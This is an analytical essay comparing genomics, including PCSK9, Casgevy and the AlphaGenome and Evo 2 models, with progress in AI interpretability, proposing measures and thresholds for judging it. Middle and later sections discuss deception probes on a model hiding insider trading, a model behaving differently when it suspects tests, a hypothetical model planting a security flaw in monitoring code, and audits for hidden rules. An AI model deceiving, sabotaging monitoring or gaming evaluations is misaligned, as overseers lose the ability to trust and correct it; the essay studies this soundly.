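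Much of the genome remained unexplained while these treatments were being developed. In 2001, two years before the *PCSK9* discovery, 42–60% of human protein-coding genes had no known or predictable function. In 2018, three years after the *PCSK9* drugs arrived, about 16% of human proteins still had no informative biological process on record. A year before researchers found the *BCL11A* enhancer, which lies in non-coding DNA, Birney estimated that a deeper account of everything the genome does was about 10% finished. These figures use different criteria, but neither treatment depended on filling in the missing knowledge.

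Both cases were unusually favourable, because explaining one gene helps most when that gene has a large effect by itself. DNA differences in three regions of the genome, including the one around *BCL11A*, account for up to half of the inherited variation in fetal haemoglobin, which is rare for a trait of this kind. In many common diseases, hundreds of differences each contribute a little.

### Predicting effects directly from DNA

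Biologists can also train a neural network to predict what a change in the DNA will do, which lets them use a genome without explaining it. Two such models appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on laboratory measurements from ENCODE and other projects. The model takes a stretch of 1 million bases and predicts what 5,930 human datasets would show along it, such as how active the genes are in a certain tissue or where the chromatin is open. To estimate the effect of a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compare the outputs, which takes less than a second.

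AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. One test was to predict whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. At a confidence threshold where 90% of predictions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the known variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model. Its predictions also reproduced a known mechanism of leukaemia, in which a tiny insertion creates a binding site that increases the activity of a cancer gene 7,500 bases away. They also highlighted a second short sequence nearby whose role is unknown.

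Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learns from DNA alone. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to predict the next base in genomes from across the living world, using 9.3 trillion bases. Given up to 1 million bases, it outputs a probability for each possible next base, and these probabilities combine into one for the whole sequence. Researchers score a variant as

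Δ = log *P*(sequence with the variant) − log *P*(reference sequence)

A strongly negative score means the variant makes the sequence look less like DNA that evolution has kept, which suggests the variant is harmful. Without any training on human variants, Evo 2 beat other models at recognising harmful variants in non-coding DNA. For single-base changes in protein-coding DNA, its two versions came fourth and fifth.

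Brixi and colleagues then trained a classifier on Evo 2's internal activity to recognise damaging variants in *BRCA1*, a gene in which faults raise the risk of breast cancer. Given one damaging variant and one other, the classifier would rate the damaging one as worse 95% of the time, though it was tested on the same gene it was trained on. On another disease gene, *Beyond the Black Box* found that a smaller version of Evo 2, without such training, scored 71% on the same measure, while the specialised model AlphaMissense scored 94%. The comparison used only 39 variants.

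The two models roughly correspond to the two sides of the ENCODE dispute. AlphaGenome predicts biochemical signatures, so it can correctly predict activity that makes no difference to the organism. Evo 2 measures something close to conservation, so it may miss functions that evolution preserves even when the exact sequence changes. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on whole genomes alone often learn less about human regulatory regions than models trained on measurements.

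### Where the predictions fail

These models predict differences between genes much better than differences between people. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, used DNA and gene activity from 953 people to test AlphaGenome on 300 genes. Across people, predicted and measured activity were negatively correlated in 971 of 3,430 gene-tissue pairs (28%), meaning the model tended to predict higher activity in people who had lower activity. An older model, Enformer, did this in 55% of cases. Simple statistical methods trained on data from individuals did better than both.

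Training a neural network on data from individuals helps only partly. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, trained one on the genomes and brain gene activity of 689 people. It made useful predictions for new people, but only for the genes in its training data. It had apparently learned which variants matter near those genes, not general rules that apply to other genes. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* found the same limit with Evo 2 and AlphaGenome. Spiro and colleagues had more success with chemical tags on DNA, where training on 100,000 regions improved predictions for new regions. More varied data may therefore eventually help with genes too.

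Some of the poor results may be due to how the models were tested. In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) studied 668 African American, Caribbean Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the measured effects of variants associated with gene activity. But many of those variants don't affect gene activity themselves and are merely inherited along with one that does. Among variants that were most likely to be responsible and were close to the start of a gene, the correlation was about 0.75 in African American participants and 0.80 in White participants, though there were few such variants. The models also distinguished likely causes from other variants at least as well in African Americans as in the other groups, even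 though most of their training data come from people of European ancestry.

Cell types pose a different problem, because nearly every cell in a body has the same DNA. A model given only DNA can't distinguish cell types from its input, so it learns a separate set of outputs for each cell type in its training data and has none for a new one. Nagai and colleagues add that training favours patterns common to many cell types, because these improve the most predictions at once. *BEND 2.0* (2026) tested AlphaGenome on 128 regulatory elements and found a correlation of 0.53 for a mutation's average effect but 0.40 for how the effect differed between biological contexts. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the model also has difficulty with regulatory elements more than 100,000 bases from the gene they control.

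### Does accurate prediction count as understanding?

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) argue in *Unlocking gene regulation with sequence-to-function models* that models like AlphaGenome have learned real rules. The models predict well on chromosomes left out of training, and they rediscover binding sequences that biologists took years to find. Anthony Costa of the chip company NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, goes further in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, saying the model has "fundamentally advanced our understanding of biological systems".

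Nagai and colleagues think success on left-out chromosomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar sequences occur on different chromosomes. They say the models have a "blurry vision" of the regulatory genome. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* made a similar objection to tests in which Evo 2 writes new DNA, since a model could do well by reproducing close relatives of its training sequences. It also pointed out that nobody had made Evo 2's genomes in a laboratory and tested them in living cells. The published paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), partly answers this with experiments in which some designed sequences had the intended pattern of open chromatin. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, answers the title's question with "Perhaps not yet".

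A reasonable test of understanding is whether a model can predict cases unlike those in its training data. By that test, the models have learned some general rules, but not enough to predict differences between people in genes they weren't trained on. A model may also contain a rule that nobody has extracted, so its success doesn't show that biologists understand more. Sparse autoencoders have helped a little. Brixi and colleagues used them to find features in Evo 2 that mark where exons begin and end, and these features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. But biologists already knew about exons. It would be more impressive if they learned something new from a feature and experiments then confirmed it.

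Doctors care more about whether prediction can resolve variants of uncertain significance, a label that NHGRI hoped would be obsolete by 2030. *Will variants of uncertain significance still exist in 2030?* (2024) argues that many or most of those in protein-coding DNA will be resolved by then. It credits better predictions along with other changes, including better rules for weighing evidence, laboratory tests that cover huge numbers of variants, and data sharing.

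Nobody seems to have published a count of how many uncertain variants AlphaGenome or Evo 2 has resolved, but there are reasons to think the number is still small. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* stresses that AlphaGenome predicts molecular effects, not disease, and Sasse and colleagues note that many variants change a gene's activity without visibly affecting the person. AlphaGenome was also only slightly better than earlier models at identifying disease-causing variants by their effect on splicing, the step in which cells remove introns from RNA, and doctors would hardly notice the difference. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.66 against 0.64 for variants deep inside introns and similar silent changes, and 0.57 against 0.55 for variants near splice sites.

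### Partial knowledge of AI models

Interpretability researchers also have tools that work without a full account of the network. One is the linear probe, the simple detector that often beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's comparisons. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included pairs of examples with instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model hiding insider trading from its employer. A probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

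The researchers considered the probes promising but not yet good enough as a defence. False alarms are one practical difficulty. If 100 in a million answers are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so a company would need a second check to sort them. A probe may also respond to something that usually accompanies deception, such as text about lying, and miss other kinds of deception.

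Researchers can also steer a model and observe the effect. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from treating its prompts as tests, for example, the model showed misaligned behaviour. This resembles the evidence from people without working PCSK9, because in both cases changing one part affected the outcome before anyone had traced all the steps between them. But the *PCSK9* evidence included the health of people who had lived with the change for decades, while researchers steering a model have to judge from its behaviour in tests.

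Partial knowledge can also help explain a single incident. Nanda imagines a model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may have been confused, and people are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Researchers would need to explain only that action, much as Abifadel and colleagues needed to explain high cholesterol in a few families.

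### Finding a fault and ruling one out

These successes may not help with the hardest safety claim, that a model has no dangerous hidden fault. The discovery of *PCSK9* was valuable regardless of what the other 20,000 or so genes do, but a claim that no fault exists depends on the parts nobody has explained. Even if researchers had explained 90% of a network, their chance of missing a fault could be well above 10%, because they tend to explain the parts with obvious effects first, and a hidden fault has no obvious effect.

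One reply is that no safety field has complete knowledge. Engineers and drug regulators try to show that serious failures are rarer than some limit, not that they are impossible. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 10,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a widely used model could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses, so the limit has to suit the number of uses and the harm from each failure.

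Medicine also has to rule out harms, and Casgevy is an example. Its editing tool finds its target by matching a short sequence, so it might also cut a similar sequence elsewhere. In 2023 Samuele Cancellieri and colleagues reported such a site for a guide that targets the *BCL11A* enhancer. The site exists only in people with a particular genetic variant, so a search of the standard reference genome would have missed it. Both the variant and sickle cell disease are most common in people of African ancestry. Regulators still approved the treatment later that year because the disease is severe and the trial results were good. Doctors are following trial patients for up to 15 years to look for late effects.

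This reply shows that a safety case doesn't need a complete explanation, but the argument relies on trials that resemble real use. Unlike a DNA-cutting enzyme, a language model that recognises tests may behave differently during them. If it does, 10,000 clean tests put a limit on its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Detectors and steering could help if researchers showed that these tools reveal a model's suspicion of being tested, or remove it. That would be a much smaller task than explaining the whole network. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was a step towards this, but it didn't establish how much suspicion remained after the steering.

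## Which signs would show interpretability moving faster or slower than genomics did?

To compare how fast two fields are moving, people have to agree on when each began and what to count, because either choice can reverse the answer.

### When did each field start?

Biologists had a complete yeast genome in 1996 and a draft human genome in 2001. Interpretability has no obvious starting date, because researchers could always read a network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the circuits programme to work published in 2020. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to small language models in 2023 and to very large ones by mid-2024.

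The table shows when interpretability would reach the age that genomics had at several points.

| What biologists knew | Years since the sequence | Same age for interpretability, from 2020 | Same age, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% of yeast genes (strict count, 2004) | 8 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 77% of yeast genes (about 2008) | 12 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 82% of yeast genes (2018) | 22 | 2042 | 2046 |
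| 82% of human genes (2025) | 24 | 2044 | 2048 |

The choice between yeast and humans makes little difference, since both took more than twenty years to reach 82%, though by different criteria. The starting date for networks matters more. If researchers have explained 77% of a leading model's parts by 2030, they will have taken ten years counting from 2020, slightly less than the twelve it took for yeast. Counting from 2024, they will have taken six years, half as long as for yeast.

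If we count from 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn neurons with an interpretable meaning, interpretability is forty years old and far behind yeast genetics. But yeast genetics was also decades old when the genome sequence came out in 1996, and biologists already knew what almost half the genes did. Interpretability researchers had no such head start in 2020, so it is fairer to compare yearly gains than total progress. The share of yeast genes with known functions rose by a little over two percentage points a year in the first twelve years after sequencing.

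A cautious rule is to count from 2020 when arguing that interpretability is faster, and from 2024 when arguing that it is slower. If the answer depends on the starting date, the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

### First explanations each year

One measure of how quickly researchers reach unexplained parts is the share of a single model's parts that get their first tested explanation in a given year. Further findings about parts that already have an explanation belong in a separate count.

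Rutherford, Lera-Ramírez and Wood (2024), in *PomBase*, report that the fission yeast database grew from 287,000 experimental annotations in January 2022 to 392,000 in November 2023, or about 57,000 a year. The list of unstudied proteins shrank only from 693 in 2019 to 618, or by 15 to 19 a year. The database gained 3,000 to 4,000 annotations for each protein that left the list. Many of those annotations were useful, because repeating an observation makes a result more trustworthy, but their number is almost no guide to how fast biologists were explaining the unknown genes.

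Nobody publishes this rate for a neural network. Transluce described every neuron in the main processing blocks of one Llama model in a single project, but did not test the descriptions by intervention. The nearest evidence comes from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate what a block of neurons computes while using only a few features at a time. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. They counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in the other transcoder in the pair.

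A transcoder with about 32,000 features had 9,800 stable ones, and one with a million had 22,000. Researchers using the larger one would have thirty times as many features to label but only a little over twice as many stable ones. Nearly half of those 22,000 were close copies of single neurons, which researchers could have studied without a transcoder. A count of first explanations should therefore include only features that turn up again in a second run.

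### Labels that predict what an intervention will do

A label is more useful if it lets someone predict what changing the part will do. To test this, researchers can draw labels at random, write down a prediction from each one, and then intervene on inputs that nobody used to write the label. If a share *p* of the predictions is right, and guessing or a random control would give *c*, a simple score is

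*S* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

*S* is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When Hibbs and colleagues knocked out yeast genes that their software had linked to mitochondria, 52% of those genes passed the test, compared with 25% of random genes, so *S* was 0.36.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They amplified one feature while the model wrote, did the same with two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of text fitted the first feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The language model chose correctly in 49% of cases when labels were based on text that activates the feature (*S* = 0.24), 55–57% when they were based on words the feature promotes (*S* roughly 0.33), and about 62% when they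 combined several kinds of evidence (*S* about 0.43).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a harder test from Anthropic's May 2026 circuits update. A language model was given three to five features with similar descriptions and had to rank them by how likely each was to steer a particular prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when the model had only activating text. It improved to 0.355 when the model also had the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features. On the scale used for yeast, these scores are about 0.09 and 0.29. The test had only ten groups of features, so the numbers are rough.

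*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score for an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The agent's descriptions of output effects scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for one of the methods Gur-Arieh and colleagues had proposed. However, the agent could see its score and revise the description for up to ten rounds, so the 66.7% measures how well a description fits known results. Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones.

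The same study shows why labels based on activating text do poorly. For 215 of 250 features, the agent found good descriptions of both the input and the output, and in 70.7% of those cases the two had different meanings. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The label "tourism" would describe the input correctly but wouldn't lead a reader to expect place names in the output.

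The best value from these real tests of prediction is therefore about 0.43, slightly above the yeast figure, but the harder ranking test gave only 0.29. The yeast predictions also had an advantage, because Hibbs and colleagues chose a single well-studied process and their most promising candidates.

### How much of the model's behaviour an explanation reproduces

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it in place of the model and comparing the outputs. The prompts should be a random sample of real use. If they can build an explanation for a share *a* of the prompts, and it reproduces a share *b* of the model's behaviour on those, they have explained a share *ab* of the behaviour overall. A favourable genomic comparison is fetal haemoglobin, where three regions of the genome account for up to half of the inherited variation.

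*Understanding AI from the Inside* estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it describes. Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Multiplying the two gives an overall estimate of 15–20%, which is probably generous because the figures come from different studies and researchers mostly chose the tasks and prompts themselves.

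*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute built from transcoders predicted the same next token as the original 0.6-billion-weight model 98.7% of the time. But the prompts all came from the stages of one memory task, 50 per stage. On more varied text, Anthropic's substitute for another small model matched the original's next token about half the time. If each token matched independently, a 20-token answer would match completely 77% of the time at the higher rate and about one time in a million at the lower one.

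Another common figure is the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence in a circuit graph passes through features rather than through the correction terms for what the features miss. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library, puts it at about 0.8 for two small models. This does not mean the features reproduce 80% of the models' behaviour. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no independent audit of how faithful such graphs are.

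### The cost of an explanation that passes its test

The relevant measure is the cost per explanation that passes testing, including the cost of failed attempts and people's time. A mouse knockout often costs $10,000 or more and may not reveal what the gene does.

Liu and colleagues used about 0.76 million tokens per feature, or roughly 0.9 million for each feature whose input and output descriptions both passed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Opus models as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, each feature that passed would cost between $4 and $22. Ten minutes of checking by an expert paid $60 an hour would add $10. Preparing the features costs little for a small model. The *CLT-Forge* team trained a full set for a Llama model with a billion weights in 17 hours on eight chips, which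 comes to $340 if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour.

Networks have their clearest lead in cost, which is hundreds of times lower than in mice. To match the early pace in yeast, researchers would need first explanations for about 9,000 of the Llama model's 459,000 neurons each year, which would cost less than $300,000 at these prices. Those explanations might be poor, however, and spending more doesn't guarantee good ones. When Liu and colleagues gave the same job to Claude Code, a general programming agent, with no limit on spending, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature and its output descriptions scored only 54.8%.

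### Explanations that survive the next model

Researchers can measure carry-over by drawing a random sample of tested explanations, looking for the matching parts in the next model on a fixed budget, and repeating the tests. The share of explanations that pass is *c* in the turnover model, and it is close to 1 for yeast.

Nobody has published *c* for successive versions of a leading model. Many features don't reappear in a second training run on the same model. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment, about 30% were stable in the smallest set and 2% in the largest. The stable features fire more often than the rest, so they account for 14% of all activity in the largest set. In one of the two training methods the researchers examined, features that didn't match a neuron tended to stay close to their random starting values, so a label for such a feature may partly describe a chance result of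 training.

Strategies for interpreting one model may carry over to another better than labels do. Liu and colleagues' agent kept notes on strategies that had worked on Gemma 2. When it applied them to a Qwen model, its output score rose from 41.7% to 49.0% and it used 14.5% fewer tokens. Such notes speed up research on the new model, but researchers still have to write new labels for it.

### Blind audits, with and without a look inside

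To measure how much interpretability tools help an audit, someone has to run it twice on the same budget, once with the tools and once without, and compare the success rates. In genomics, the comparable test was the first CAFA contest, held about ten years after the draft human genome, in which the best methods for predicting protein function clearly beat simply copying annotations from similar sequences.

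*Pando* (2026) shows why the second audit is necessary. If the auditor could have learned the answer by questioning the model, success with an internal tool may come only from asking better questions. *Pando* trained models to follow hidden decision rules. When the models explained their rules truthfully, plain prompting did at least as well as every internal method. Internal methods helped only when the models gave no explanation or a false one. Those cases matter most for safety, but an average over all cases would hide the benefit.

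*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that the best external tool raised an auditing agent's success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%. The internal tools, which look inside the model, averaged 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, compared with 40.2% for chat. So far, they have done worse than the best external tool. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal tools.

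Planted faults may also make internal tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the names had caused it. They collected many such edits and asked a second AI model to predict which ones changed the behaviour.

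Three tools that describe a network's internal activity gave the predictor no advantage over reading the transcript. This was true for predictors from three companies, and it remained true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the relevant cases. A planted fault is easier to spot because it often shows up inside the network as a concept that isn't in the prompt.

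In this test, the tools could read the network but not alter it, whereas in practice anyone could have run the edit to check the answer. The result is a warning about harder questions where no such check exists, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas that others can then verify. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of strange behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

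### Goals that keep their original criteria

For this measure, someone records each dated goal with its original published criterion. When the date arrives, outsiders check whether people are judging the goal by that criterion or by a later one. The thale cress committee's 2002 plan fails this check, because by 2005 plant biologists had proposed easier benchmarks.

It is too early to tell whether interpretability will meet its dated goals as originally stated, since none is due yet. The signs so far are mixed. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of aim and gave reasons, which is better than quietly redefining the old goal. But Anthropic never defined "most model problems" in its 2027 target, so there is hardly any criterion to judge it by.

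Interpretability methods make it hard to set a fixed goal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed whether four common families of methods produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None met all three standards, and sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a proposal for a shared platform for tracking and auditing interpretability claims across papers. The platform could also hold a register of goals.

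### Thresholds

These measures have no agreed thresholds, so the ones below are judgements, based on the genomic figures where possible. They would be most useful in 2028 on the earlier clock and 2032 on the later one, when interpretability will be as old as yeast genomics was in 2004.

| Measure | Faster than genomics | Slower than genomics |
|---|---|---|
| First tested explanations | More than 2% of a fixed model's parts a year, for several years | Less than 0.5% a year |
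| Labels that predict interventions | *S* above 0.5 on a random sample | *S* below 0.3 |
| Behaviour reproduced | More than half, on random real prompts | Less than a quarter |
| Cost per explanation that passes | Under $1,000 on a leading model, including people's time | Over $10,000 |
| Carry-over to the next model | Above 0.9, so that replacement costs little | Below 0.5 |
| Gain in blind audits | At least 10 percentage points over the best external methods, on faults nobody planted | No gain |
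| Original criteria | Outsiders score the goal by its first criterion | The authors replace the criterion before the date |

Results between the two columns would mean the two fields are moving at about the same pace. Genomics already has almost complete carry-over, so interpretability can at best match it on that measure.

### Numbers that look like progress

The number of labelled features is the easiest figure to misread, because whoever trains the autoencoder or transcoder chooses the total number of features. The percentage labelled isn't much more reliable. A team with labels for 800,000 of a million features can raise its coverage from 80% to 95% by discarding 158,000 of the unlabelled ones as noise.

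Automated label scores, such as the SAEBench score used in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), test only how well a label predicts when a feature fires, and even a nearly perfect detection score can mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. On average, the best neuron for each phrase ranked a passage containing the phrase above one without it 98.8% of the time. But the phrase almost never appeared in the text that activated those neurons most strongly, whereas for transcoder features it appeared 75.6% of the time. The neurons were apparently responding to something that tends to accompany the phrase.

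Two reasonable scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Transcoders reconstructed the activity of a Gemma layer more accurately than a small selection of its most active neurons did. But the neurons, with a simple correction, preserved the model's predictions better, so some of what the transcoders captured made little difference to the output.

Testing a measure on something that has learned nothing catches some of these problems. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used collections of labelled photographs to apply several measures to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activity. On one measure, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues had similar results with partly random autoencoders. A measure that fails this check can't support a claim about progress, however fast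 its scores rise.

Low scores can mislead as well. On AxBench, which tests how well researchers can steer a model towards a chosen concept, autoencoder features scored 0.165 out of 2 and ordinary prompting scored 0.894. Much of the poor result was due to the choice of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes later work that labelled and selected the features more carefully, which brought them close to a standard fine-tuning method, though still below prompting.

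A team could also game the seven measures by testing only the labels it trusts, using prompts from one narrow task, leaving failed attempts out of the cost, or calling a lightly retrained version "the next model". It could also compare its internal tools with a weak external one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists selected examples and missing baselines among the field's current faults. The simplest protection is to let outsiders draw the samples and choose the baseline.

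### Scoring an announcement that "95% of features are labelled"

Suppose a company announces in 2028 that it has labelled 95% of the 10 million features in its leading model. A language model wrote the labels from text that activates each feature, and the labels predict with 90% accuracy when a feature will fire. On the earlier clock, 2028 corresponds to 2004 for yeast, when biologists knew 60–70% of the genes by the strict count, so the company seems well ahead.

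If outsiders then ran the tests and got results like those published in 2025 and 2026, the seven measures would come out as follows:

- **First tested explanations:** no score. The company has tested none of the labels by intervention. If only 2% of the features are stable, as in the largest transcoder, the 10 million include about 200,000 that a second training run would find.
- **Labels that predict interventions:** slower. Labels written from activating text alone have an *S* of about 0.24.
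- **Behaviour reproduced:** slower. A list of labels reproduces nothing by itself, and circuits would account for perhaps 15–20%.
- **Cost:** faster. If it costs $20 to test a label and about a quarter of the labels pass, each success costs around $80.
- **Carry-over:** no score until the next model arrives. The low stability within one model is a bad sign.
- **Gain in blind audits:** slower. Internal tools have not yet beaten the best external ones.
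- **Original criteria:** slower, if the company had earlier promised to detect most problems in its models and now offers labels as proof of success.

The announcement would therefore be ahead on one measure, behind on four and impossible to score on two. Different test results could change this tally even if the 95% stayed the same. If outsiders tested 1,000 randomly chosen labels and 700 of them led to the right choice among three sets of text, *S* would be 0.55, better than the yeast predictions. At $20 a label, the test would cost $20,000, a small sum for a company that had just labelled millions of features.
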